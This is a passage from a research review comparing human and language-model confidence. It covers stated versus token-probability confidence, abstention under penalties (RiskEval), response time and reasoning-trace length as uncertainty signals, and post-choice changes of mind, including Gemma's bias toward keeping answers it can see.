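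Kumaran's second argument is that in several combinations the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, to as low as 0.40, so answers with a *lower* residual were more often right. He thinks this rules out the strongest version of the first explanation. But the subtraction alone can produce such a reversal. Suppose a model labels two answers "Almost certain" and one has a higher token probability. The straight line predicts higher stated confidence for that answer, so subtracting the prediction leaves it with the lower residual. That answer is also more likely to be right, so the residual tends to rank such pairs in the wrong order. With only ten labels, there must be many such pairs.

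Kumaran also did the reverse, removing stated confidence from token-probability confidence. This residual had a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention. The two residuals predicted abstention about equally well, with no reliable difference between them. In these models, then, stated confidence differs from token-probability confidence mainly by tracking correctness less well, and it isn't clearly better at tracking commitment.

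Evidence from activations is similar. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's activations from just after it had answered, before it saw the option to abstain. The probes predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. It is striking that the decision was so predictable before the model saw the option. The gap between the two scores is less surprising, because the model computes the decision from nearly the same text, while correctness depends on facts it may not have. A probe that detected the model's own estimate of correctness could give the same two results.

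### Models that reason first

The gap also appeared in four models that reason before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode. Kumaran tested them on four benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Stated confidence predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median gap of +0.16.

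Token-probability confidence is a much weaker comparison here. A reasoning model's final answer is usually determined by the reasoning before it, so its probability is close to 1. To get more informative probabilities on two of the benchmarks, Kumaran cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length, asked for the current answer and read the token probabilities there. Even so, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations where he had both signals. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, the AUROCs were 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.54 for token probability.

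Token probability therefore can't control for the evidence in the residual analysis of reasoning models as it did for the other models. After Kumaran removed the effects of token probability and of whether each answer was right, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention. But removing a poor measure of the evidence leaves most of the evidence's effect in place. The models' reasoning is also a source of shared noise, because Kumaran showed it to them both when he asked for their confidence and when he asked them to commit or abstain. A persuasive but mistaken argument could raise both confidence and commitment.

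### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

These experiments mainly test whether models withhold the answers they are less confident about. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models withhold enough answers when the penalty for mistakes is high. In its framework, RiskEval, a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points, with λ set in the prompt at between 0.1 and 100.

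If the model's confidence is c, answering is worth c − (1 − c)λ points on average. This is the formula for bets from the previous section, with the penalty in place of a person's dislike of losses, so a model that wants as many points as possible should answer only if

$$c\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of 0.1, the model should answer whenever it is at least 9% confident. The threshold rises to 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100.

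Wang and colleagues tested models from several companies on graduate-level science questions, school mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence and rate of abstention changed little, and they kept answering almost every question. The results below are for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above, with scores adjusted for the size of the penalty.

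| Model | Mean stated confidence | Decisions that fit the model's stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

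The other five were GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-4-Maverick, Gemma-3n-E4B and DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking. For the last column, the researchers ignored each model's decision and applied the threshold to its stated confidence. This raised the score of all ten models.

On the harder benchmarks, the models' decisions about whether to answer matched their stated confidence well up to a penalty of 5, but quickly stopped matching it at higher penalties. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift into unstable behaviour, but a model that answers every question would produce the same curve. A stated confidence of 85% justifies answering when the penalty is 5 (a threshold of 83%) but not when the penalty is 10.

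### Good ranking, bad threshold

RiskEval is consistent with the finding that confidence predicts abstention. Suppose a model states 95%, 80%, 60% and 30% confidence in four answers and withholds only the last. Its stated confidence has a perfect AUROC for abstention because it withheld the answer it was least sure of. With a penalty of 10 points for a wrong answer, however, it should also have withheld the second and third. If its confidence is well calibrated, answering those loses 1.2 and 3.4 points on average, while answering the first gains only 0.45.

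AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so Kumaran's decision–truth gap would be the same whether this model withheld answers sensibly or far too rarely, and it can't be used to judge whether a model's caution suits the stakes. RiskEval can, but a model that almost never abstains gives little evidence about how it chooses which answers to withhold.

The prompts also differed in ways that could explain much of the difference in abstention. Phase 2 of the four-phase study encouraged abstention by suggesting that some questions had no right answer, and Phase 4 stated the threshold as a percentage. RiskEval gave a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. Wang and colleagues also told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. This made almost no difference, but the instruction doesn't state that a penalty of 10 calls for 91% confidence. The studies also used mostly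 different models and questions. A fairer comparison would give the same models the same questions twice, once with "you lose 10 points for a wrong answer" and once with "answer only if you are at least 91% sure".

Models can respond to risk in other settings. Servajean and Servajean found that GPT-5 needed much more evidence before giving an answer that the prompt described as risky. But it was choosing between two answers, not deciding whether to abstain. People in Fleming and Dolan's experiment bet less boldly as the stakes rose, although they had no reason to under the simple formula. The models in RiskEval hardly changed their behavior, even though they had a strong reason to under that formula.

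Making a model follow its stated confidence wouldn't be enough to fix its decisions. Every score in the last column of the RiskEval table is below zero or rounds to it, and the same is true of the other five models, so each would have done better by never answering. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error of the models' stated confidence ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, so they often stated enough confidence to pass the threshold when they were wrong, although Wang and colleagues describe them as knowing their own uncertainty.

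Recalibrating the numbers would stop most of those losses. Kumaran's team used a separate set of questions to recalibrate stated confidence, which cut its calibration error from between 0.16 and 0.27 to 0.03 or less. But recalibration can't improve discrimination. GPT-4o was right on 64% of their questions, and its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so its recalibrated confidence would mostly stay close to 64%. With a penalty of 10, following the threshold rule would then mean withholding nearly every answer, including hundreds of right ones.

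## What does response time say about confidence that a rating does not?

Ratings, bets and abstentions all require a decision about the answer as well as the answer itself. Every answer has a response time, so an experimenter can record it without asking the person to think about confidence. People are usually slower when they are less sure. Models of evidence accumulation explain why, and show when to trust a slow answer more than a fast one.

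### Why a slow choice is probably a hard one

In the earlier dot example, the observer got a single reading of the evidence on each trial. In an accumulation model, the observer gets a stream of noisy readings and keeps a running total, which rises with readings that favour "right" and falls with those that favour "left". The observer answers "right" when the total reaches an upper bound and "left" when it reaches a lower one. The same process therefore determines both the choice and how long it takes.

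Let a be the distance from the starting point to either bound, and v the average speed at which the total drifts towards the correct one. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 after one second, the chance of a correct choice is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}.$$

Time doesn't appear in this formula, so among trials of equal difficulty, slow choices are right exactly as often as fast ones. The total doesn't indicate accuracy either, because it is always the same distance from the start when the observer chooses. If every trial were equally hard and the bounds never moved, the observer would have no reason to trust one choice more than another.

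Difficulty usually varies, though, and the observer doesn't know how hard each trial is. Suppose half the trials are easy (v = 2), half are hard (v = 0.5), and the bounds are at a distance of 1. The observer is right on 98% of easy trials and 73% of hard ones. When a choice takes t seconds, the odds that the trial was easy are $3.34\,e^{-1.875t}$ to 1.

| Time taken to decide | Chance that the trial was easy | Chance that the choice is right |
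|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 68% | 90% |
| 0.5 s | 57% | 87% |
| 1 s | 34% | 82% |
| 2 s | 7% | 75% |

An observer who has learned this relationship can use elapsed time to judge how likely a choice is to be right.

The psychologist Douglas Vickers offered a different explanation in the 1970s. In his balance-of-evidence account, each answer has its own running total of evidence. The person chooses the answer whose total reaches its bound first, and their confidence depends on how far behind the other total is. On hard trials, the totals tend to stay close and take a long time to reach a bound, so this account also predicts lower confidence in slow choices. But two choices with the same final margin should feel equally certain however long they took, because time does not affect confidence directly.

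### Adding time without adding evidence

Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, tried to separate the effects of evidence and decision time on confidence. Six people watched moving dots and decided whether they were drifting up or down. They answered with one eye movement to a bar at the top or bottom of the screen, and where they looked along the bar showed how confident they were. Because they reported their choice and confidence together, they could not use later evidence to revise their confidence.

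When the motion was equally strong, all six people were less confident in their slower choices. This held when the researchers repeated the same sequence of dots, so random differences between displays can't explain it. Response time didn't fully account for confidence, because among equally slow choices, people were less confident when the motion was weaker.

Five of the six people were more confident in their errors when the motion was stronger, which is harder for a single-reading model to explain. In such a model, strong motion makes a badly misleading reading unlikely, so any errors should come from readings near the midpoint, and people should feel unsure of them. Elapsed time can explain the result, because strong motion tends to end a decision sooner, even when the answer is wrong.

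In a second experiment, with five people, the researchers tried to change response time alone. On half of the trials with the weakest motion, they played the preceding 160 milliseconds of dots backwards, which roughly cancelled the evidence those dots had provided. Choices took 223 milliseconds longer on average. Accuracy didn't detectably change, in a test that could have picked up a difference of about 4.5 percentage points. Confidence fell by about as much as expected from the extra time.

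The cancellation was only approximate, because playing dots backwards doesn't undo the random activity in a person's brain. Accuracy may also have fallen, but in four of the five people confidence fell by more than this could explain. Vickers's account could still be right if the reversed dots had brought the losing total closer to its bound, but that should also have produced more errors. Kiani and colleagues propose a compromise in which confidence depends on both the losing total and the elapsed time.

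If people judge their confidence partly by how long they took to answer, a rating already includes some information from response time. Agreement between a slow answer and a low rating is then weaker confirmation than it seems, because the slowness may have partly caused the rating.

### How closely times and ratings agree

People very reliably report less confidence when they take longer to respond. In a preregistered test with 47 people, *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* found this pattern even after controlling for the evidence shown and whether the answer was right. On individual trials, however, response time and confidence are only weakly correlated. *How Sure is the Driver?* found a correlation of −0.27 when drivers decided whether to turn left through a gap in traffic, and *Left or right?* found correlations of −0.12 and −0.33 in two experiments on judging width. Squaring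 these correlations suggests that times and ratings share only 1% to 11% of their variation, so response time is a poor substitute for a confidence rating of a single answer.

It also matters which response is timed. *Confidence response times* (Chen and Rahnev, 2023) examined how long people took to give the confidence rating itself, using three large datasets from the Confidence Database, a shared collection of experiments. Earlier studies had found that people gave high ratings faster, and some researchers had built theories of confidence on this. But Chen and Rahnev found that people were fastest with whichever rating they used most often, whether high or low. A quick low rating may therefore only mean that the person often gives low ratings.

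Other people can also infer confidence from speed. In *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions*, Patel, Fleming and Kilner (2012) had people judge which of two images contained a patch with higher contrast. People answered by moving a marble into one of two holes, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. More confident people started moving sooner and moved faster. Thirteen people then watched 390 silent clips of two others doing the task. Every clip began 300 milliseconds before the hand moved, so viewers couldn't see how long the decision had taken. They still gave higher confidence ratings when the actors had felt more confident, and their ratings separated the actors' right answers from wrong ones better than chance, though less well than the actors' own ratings did.

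Viewers seemed to judge the movements against their own speed. Of the ten who thought the actors were more confident than they had been themselves, eight moved more slowly than the actors. All three who thought the actors were less confident moved faster. So the same movement can look confident to one person and hesitant to another. A researcher who compares people by their response times faces the same problem.

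### When the clock misleads

A person may answer slowly because the question is hard or because they are being careful. In the accumulation model, both lengthen response time, but difficulty lowers accuracy while caution raises it. In the example above, moving the bounds from 1 to 2, which represents more caution, raises accuracy on hard trials from 73% to 88% and the average decision time from 0.9 to 3 seconds.

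In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts (2022) changed people's caution directly by telling 32 people to be as fast as possible in some blocks of a dot task and as accurate as possible in others. The dots were equally hard to judge throughout.

| | Told to be fast | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 650 ms | 832 ms |
| Accuracy | 76.2% | 78.8% |
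| Mean confidence (1 to 6) | 4.55 | 4.65 |
| M-ratio | 0.74 | 0.51 |

People were faster but slightly *less* confident when they hurried. Anyone who treated speed as a sign of confidence would have concluded the opposite.

Hurrying also produced more fast errors. When the bounds are close to the starting point, a brief run of noise can trigger the wrong answer. People often notice such a mistake immediately, because more evidence arrives after the choice. In that case the fast response suggests high confidence, but a rating given a moment later doesn't, and the rating is the better guide. Response times for guesses are also difficult to interpret. Someone who knows they have no idea may guess at once, while someone else searches their memory for ten seconds before guessing. A third person also takes ten seconds but remembers the answer. Response time doesn't distinguish the last two people,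 and it makes the first look the most certain.

People spend part of the response time seeing the stimulus and moving rather than deciding. Researchers estimate this non-decision time by fitting an accumulation model. In Desender and colleagues' experiment, it was 306 milliseconds under speed instructions and 349 milliseconds under accuracy instructions. Subtracting it may not leave a purer measure of confidence, because Patel and colleagues found that movement speed also carries information about confidence.

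The last row of the table shows a problem with M-ratio, which was higher when people rushed. Desender's team argue that it rose because people were less cautious, not because they judged their answers better. Lowering the bounds reduces d′ and replaces some errors that are hard to detect with premature ones that are easy to detect. Both changes raise M-ratio. In simulations of 100 observers, M-ratio fell as the bounds rose (a correlation of −0.55), even though the simulated quality of metacognition was unrelated to the bounds.

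The team also reanalysed data from 430 people who had received no instructions about speed. Those with higher fitted bounds again tended to have lower M-ratios, although one of the four datasets didn't show this. So a difference in M-ratio between two groups may reflect only how careful each group was. But one study that the team mention found that bilinguals had lower M-ratios than monolinguals and were also faster. If they were faster because their bounds were lower, their M-ratios should have been higher, so caution can't explain the difference.

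Desender's team propose an alternative called v-ratio, which divides the speed at which evidence accumulates after the choice by the speed before it. V-ratio didn't differ detectably between the two instructions. But it requires precise timing of the confidence rating, and it can be distorted if hurrying changes how quickly evidence accumulates, as some earlier experiments found.

### Trace length in reasoning models

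A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its trace, before it answers. The trace's length is the closest thing a language model has to a response time. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested whether answers are correct more often when the trace is shorter. They used six reasoning models, all built on Qwen2.5, and ten datasets ranging from trivia to medical questions.

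On average, trace length separated right from wrong answers about as well as stated confidence, with AUROCs within 0.03 of each other in every model. For OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC of trace length was 0.73 across all ten datasets and ranged from 0.62 to 0.81. The two signals were only loosely correlated, and adding them after putting them on the same scale gave the best result in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Trace length therefore contains information about correctness that is missing from these models' stated confidence.

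Devic and colleagues also examined whether trace length predicts correctness only because harder questions need longer answers. They sorted 10,000 mathematics problems by difficulty and found that length still predicted correctness among problems at the same level. But the levels came from GPT-4o's ratings, and a problem it rated as average may be hard for another model. In the accumulation model, time is informative because it reflects how hard a trial was for that observer. Length therefore carries information that GPT-4o's ratings don't, but it may still be a measure of how hard the problem was for the model that wrote the trace.

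They prefer an explanation based on "forking" tokens, words such as "maybe" and "wait", after which many continuations are likely. Longer traces contain more of them, and counting how often the 50 with the most uncertain continuations appear worked about as well as measuring length. The two explanations are compatible, since a model may reach more forks on problems that are hard for it.

Their claim that the signal emerges only after training for reasoning has held up less well. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight models on a standard mathematics benchmark and, contrary to its preregistered prediction, found a mean AUROC for length of 0.872 in reasoning models and 0.878 in the others. This is probably because any model writes out its working on a mathematics problem, whereas an ordinary model may answer a trivia question in a few words.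 The signal's AUROC also fell by between 0.08 and 0.22 when the researchers applied it to a benchmark other than the one they had fitted it on.

Longer traces sometimes go with better answers. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), most models did slightly better when they wrote more. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.50 for the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 for the longest quarter. Even where wrong answers do tend to have longer traces, length is a weak guide to whether a single answer is right. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median trace for a wrong answer was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median for a right one, depending on the benchmark, but that the two distributions overlapped substantially.

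*U-Space* also describes an experiment that resembles Kiani's reversed dots. The researchers kept the question and answer fixed and padded the trace with text that shouldn't have changed how certain the model was. The padding raised some of the uncertainty scores they calculated from the trace and lowered others. A closer match to the human experiment would pad the trace and then ask the model how confident it is.

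### Do models and people slow down on the same problems?

De Varda and colleagues' preprint, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, reports that the length of a model's reasoning trace predicts human response times. According to Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, the correlation for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.57 between problems of the same kind, and was 0.97 between the averages for seven kinds of task, though the second figure is based on only those seven data points. Reading time could also inflate such correlations, since longer questions take longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for question length and still found a clear correlation for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

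Hu and Wang compared easier and harder arithmetic problems, such as adding two numbers and adding three, and models wrote longer traces for the harder ones in 47 of 48 comparisons. Critics suspect that models have merely learned to be verbose, because they write long traces even for 2 + 2. The result is good evidence against the simplest version of this objection.

Hu and Wang's main result is less convincing. They ran two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and the match with human response times was almost the same at all three settings. But the setting barely changed the length of the traces, and on arithmetic it made almost no difference. Hu and Wang had said in advance that the test would be uninformative if this happened. They conclude that the setting only limits how much the model may write. That may be true of these two models, but it isn't true of reasoning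 models in general. *Exstill* (2026) cites figures from DeepSeek showing that a higher effort setting lengthened DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's answers on a mathematics competition from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens.

These correlations show that people and models spend longer on many of the same problems. This would also happen if both were sensitive to difficulty but neither could tell whether its answers were right, so the correlations do not show that trace length measures a model's confidence.

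### Where the comparison with response time fails

A person can think about a one-word answer for one second or for ten. A standard language model runs through the same layers once for every token, whether the question is easy or hard, so a model that answers immediately has nothing like a decision time. How long a user waits also depends on the hardware and how busy it is. Only the number of tokens can vary with the problem, and it depends on several things besides uncertainty.

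Training also affects response length. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the traces of DeepSeek-R1-Zero grew steadily longer during reinforcement learning. A common method, GRPO, can create a link between length and errors because it spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so each token in a longer wrong answer gets a smaller penalty. Devic and colleagues trained a small model separately with GRPO and with a version that removes this bias. Length became slightly more informative with both, and its average AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.59 with the corrected version. Length can therefore become more informative without the bias, but more than two thirds of that small gain came from two of the ten datasets.

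Trace length can vary much more between models than between questions. In *OckBench* (2025), Qwen3.5-9B wrote an average of 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right, while a much larger model from the same family wrote 26,200 and got 67.5% right. Effort settings work like telling people to hurry or take care. Raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort increased its average score on eight benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, so the longer traces were more accurate. A token limit can also cut a trace off before the model has settled on an answer, as a deadline can with people. Trace length is therefore only worth comparing between answers from the same model, on similar questions, at the same settings.

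Even then, a trace doesn't end when the model reaches a bound. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that DeepSeek-R1 often goes through several rounds of checking after it has found the correct answer. A person's response time stops at the choice, but the length of such a trace also includes the time spent reconsidering it. Recording where the final answer first appears would separate the time before the choice from the time after it, and give researchers something closer to a response time.

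## Why does confidence change after the choice is made?

Response time is measured only until a person acts, but the brain keeps processing what the person has seen. Someone may answer "left", feel sure, and have doubts half a second later, although nothing new has appeared on the screen.

### Evidence that arrives too late for the choice

Seeing and moving take time, so when a person's hand starts to move, the last few hundred milliseconds of the display have not yet influenced the decision. In 2009, Resulaj and colleagues found that this late evidence can reverse a choice.

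*Metacognition in human decision-making* describes an experiment in which people judged which way dots were drifting by moving a handle to a target about 20 cm away on the left or right. On some trials, the hand set off towards one target and then swerved to the other. These swerves corrected errors more often than they spoiled right answers. On such trials, the dots had happened to favour the first choice early on and the other one towards the end. The dots vanished as soon as the handle moved, so people must have been using motion from just before the movement. *Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making* notes that only a continuous movement makes the reversal visible, so button presses would have hidden it.

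In 2010, Pleskac and Busemeyer built late processing into a model of confidence called two-stage dynamic signal detection. A running total of evidence reaches a bound and triggers the choice, as in the accumulation models of the previous section. The total keeps changing until the person rates their confidence, and the rating depends on the total at that moment.

In an invented example, all trials are equally hard, the bounds are at +10 for "right" and −10 for "left", and each unit of evidence multiplies the odds that "right" is correct by 1.22. An observer who answers "right" at +10 has an 88% chance of being correct. If late evidence pulls the total down to +4 before the rating, the observer's confidence should be 69%. If it pulls the total down to −2, confidence in "right" should be 40%, and the observer would now prefer "left".

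On average, the delay makes ratings more informative. The total in favour of the chosen answer is always 10 at the moment of choice, but afterwards it tends to rise if the answer was right and fall if it was wrong. If the average drift is 10 units per second and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 units after one second, a rating given τ seconds after the choice has an AUROC of $\Phi(\sqrt{2\tau})$.

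| Delay before the rating | Average total after a right answer | Average total after a wrong answer | AUROC of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 s | 11 | 9 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 s | 14 | 6 | 0.81 |
| 1 s | 20 | 0 | 0.92 |

The observer is right on 88% of trials in every row. Only the delay differs between the first row and the last, but someone comparing them might conclude that the slower rater has much better insight.

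### Does late evidence change confidence in people?

In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016) adapted the handle experiment to find out. They used four targets so that one movement showed both the direction a person chose and whether their confidence was high or low. The analysis covers four people, who each did between 5,000 and about 9,000 trials.

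Roughly the last 400 milliseconds of motion influenced where the hand ended up but not where it first headed. When people swerved from high to low confidence, this late motion had tended to favour the direction they hadn't chosen, and when they swerved from low to high, it had supported their choice. They changed their choice, their confidence or both on 2.0% to 8.8% of trials, and they changed their confidence more often than their choice.

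The researchers then analyzed the data as if they had asked for confidence only after the choice. They compared how well initial and final confidence separated right first choices from wrong ones. Final confidence did better in 18 of 19 comparisons, 13 of which were individually reliable. Van den Berg and colleagues attribute this gain to a single process that hadn't finished when people first chose, because the late evidence also led people to revise their choices. In an ordinary experiment, the gain could be mistaken for evidence that confidence has a separate source from the choice.

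Their analysis relies on chance variations in the dots. *Post choice information integration* (2015) reports a more direct test that changed what people could see between the choice and the rating. In all three experiments, this changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Recordings from inside the brains of patients with epilepsy also fit the two-stage idea. *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence and changes of mind* traces accumulation to one region before the decision and to the insula after it.

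Late evidence probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Hellmann (2023) fitted several models to choices, ratings and response times from two experiments, and the two-stage model did not fit acceptably. The only model that did also accumulates evidence after the choice, but adds a separate estimate of how clear the stimulus was. Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, found that people sometimes reversed a choice even when they received no further evidence after it. Most of these reversals followed unusually slow first responses. Reversals in earlier experiments had not shown this pattern, so the researchers suspected a different mechanism.

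### The pull of a choice already made

People also resist changing their minds, and some of this resistance is reasonable. An observer whose evidence totals +10 in favor of "right" needs more than 10 units of contrary evidence before "left" becomes the better answer. Resistance is a bias only if the observer gives contrary evidence less weight than it deserves.

Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, tried to separate reasonable reliance on an earlier answer from biased use of new evidence. People judged the direction of moving dots, rated their confidence, saw a second sample of dots, and answered again. Both samples always moved in the same direction, so the second was always worth using. In a model of the final choices and their timing, people who were confident in their first answer started the second decision closer to it. But they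 also accumulated new evidence faster when it supported that answer than when it opposed it, and this difference grew with confidence.

Brain recordings from 25 people showed the same pattern. The researchers trained a classifier to predict left or right choices from brain activity during the first sample, then tracked its output during the second. After a low-confidence choice, the output shifted towards whichever direction the dots were moving. After a high-confidence choice, it shifted more strongly when the motion supported the choice and hardly at all when the motion opposed it.

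One weakness of the task is that the two samples always agreed, so people saw opposing evidence only after an error. Whatever caused a confident error, such as a passing tendency to see rightward motion, could still have been present during the second sample. To test the role of confidence itself, the team altered the display in a way that raised confidence without changing accuracy. Confidence rose by an average of only 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, but people whose confidence rose more tended to show a larger drop in changes of mind (a correlation of −0.69 among 28 people, replicated in two further groups). That supports the team's account, although a correlation between people is weaker evidence than an average effect of the display would have been.

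In the invented example, suppose the observer counts net evidence against the choice at half its value. A fall from +10 to +4 then counts as a fall to +7, and confidence is 80% instead of 69%. A fall from +10 to −2 counts as a fall to +4, so the observer reports 69% and keeps an answer that is probably wrong. A researcher who sees only the 69% can't tell whether the observer is unbiased and the evidence fell to +4, or biased and it fell to −2.

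Van den Berg and colleagues also found that all four participants needed more evidence to reverse a choice than they would have needed to make the opposite choice initially. But reversing it meant redirecting a moving arm, and the effort alone may have discouraged them.

### Measures taken at different moments

Delay and commitment both make confidence measures harder to compare. The observer in the example might answer quickly when the total is +10, rate confidence in that answer when the total is +4, and be offered a bet on it when the total is −2. The quick response suggests high confidence, the rating is 69%, and the observer bets low. If losses count twice as much as gains, a confidence of 69% would justify the high bet, so the rating and the bet seem to conflict, even though each was accurate when the observer gave it.

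Experimenters can guard against this by having people report choice and confidence in a single movement, as Kiani's and van den Berg's teams did, or by recording exactly when each response occurs. They can also let people revise their answer when they rate their confidence. If someone who has lost confidence in "right" switches to "left", their choice and confidence still agree, and the apparent conflict came from comparing an early choice with a late rating.

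### When a model sees its own answer

A language model has no late sensory evidence. Once it has produced an answer, it does no further processing until more text arrives. But its input can change, because in an ordinary conversation the model's answer becomes part of the text from which it computes its next reply.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues used this to separate a model's confidence from the influence of its earlier answer in *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). The figures here come from their 2025 preprint, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, which focuses on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google.

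Gemma chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and researchers calculated its confidence from the token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy. A second prompt repeated the question and asked for a final answer. It either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice from a fictitious model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers made this adviser agree with Gemma, disagree or give no answer. They asked Gemma 2,000 questions under every combination of conditions.

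Researchers compared Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with that of an ideal observer who combined Gemma's initial confidence with the advice. Seeing its own answer again gives Gemma no new information about a city's latitude, so it shouldn't affect Gemma's confidence.

| Advice | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer shown | Confidence against the ideal, hidden | Confidence against the ideal, shown |
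|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0 points | +21 points |
| Agrees | almost 0% | 0% | +5 points | +9 points |
| Disagrees | 85% | 39% | −30 points | +9 points |

(The 12% is calculated from the preprint's averages.) Without advice, showing Gemma its own answer made it overconfident by 21 points and stopped it from ever changing that answer. This is a choice-supportive bias, a tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it.

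Gemma also gave far too much weight to disagreement. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the odds on its answer should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 1.7, or 63% confidence, so it should keep its answer. An ideal observer switches only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched even when its confidence was well above the adviser's accuracy.

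| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal observer switches if its confidence is below | Gemma switched more often than not if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The advice in the top row was worthless, and Gemma was told in the prompt that 50% was chance. It still usually followed the advice unless its own confidence was at least 77%. On average, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while agreement moved it 1.1 times as far.

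When Gemma saw both its own answer and an opposing one, its confidence was only 9 points too high because two large errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Kumaran's team estimate that Gemma still overweighted disagreement by a factor of two in this condition. The estimate is rough because it subtracts the same average boost from every answer, even though an answer already near 100% confidence has little room to rise.

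To test whether Gemma was just copying the answer it was shown, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes presented a wrong answer as its own. Gemma changed these wrong answers 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the answer was really its own, so it was still taking the question into account. In another experiment, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. The bias toward keeping a visible answer disappeared: Gemma changed the answer on 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. An ideal observer would instead give weight to the other model's answer, which is new evidence, and ignore a repeat of its own.

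The researchers compare this with a human experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon, in which people first said which side of a boundary some dots were moving towards and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates were heavily biased towards the side they had chosen. But the researchers could obtain Gemma's confidence and then remove all memory of the choice, which nobody can do with people.

Gemma, however, overreacted to opposing evidence, whereas Rollwage's participants neglected it after confident choices. This doesn't show that people and models differ in general, because the tasks were too different: the participants saw additional dots, while Gemma read about an adviser's opinion. Giving people the same advice that Gemma received, with the same stated accuracies, would be a fairer comparison.

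GPT-4o and the larger Gemma 3 27B showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, but the team couldn't measure its confidence. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* that the bias varied greatly with the prompt's wording and how much context they kept, and that it may be weaker in larger models.

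### Asking before and after

Kumaran's team measured token probabilities. Stated confidence may respond differently, particularly if it reflects readiness to commit, as *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* proposes. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and four chatbots to estimate how many items they would get right in a drawing game and two sets of factual questions, and asked again once they had finished.

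People's second estimates of their scores were more accurate than their first in two of the three tasks and no less accurate in the other. ChatGPT's and Gemini's estimates tended to get worse. Claude Haiku's improved in both of the tasks it took, and Claude Sonnet's improved in one and got worse in the other. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from the experience of answering, such as how hard it was to recall a fact, and that chatbots have no such experience. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Haiku improved. Because these were estimates of a total score, they don't show whether confidence in a particular answer became more or less accurate.

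A person's later confidence rating can be more accurate because it uses evidence that arrived too late to affect the choice. A model asked for its confidence after answering may also give a more accurate rating if the new prompt leads it to work through the problem again, but some of any rise in confidence may come from seeing that it has already answered. Researchers can test for this effect by asking the same question with the answer visible, hidden, and attributed to another model.

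## Is confidence read off the evidence for the choice or computed separately?

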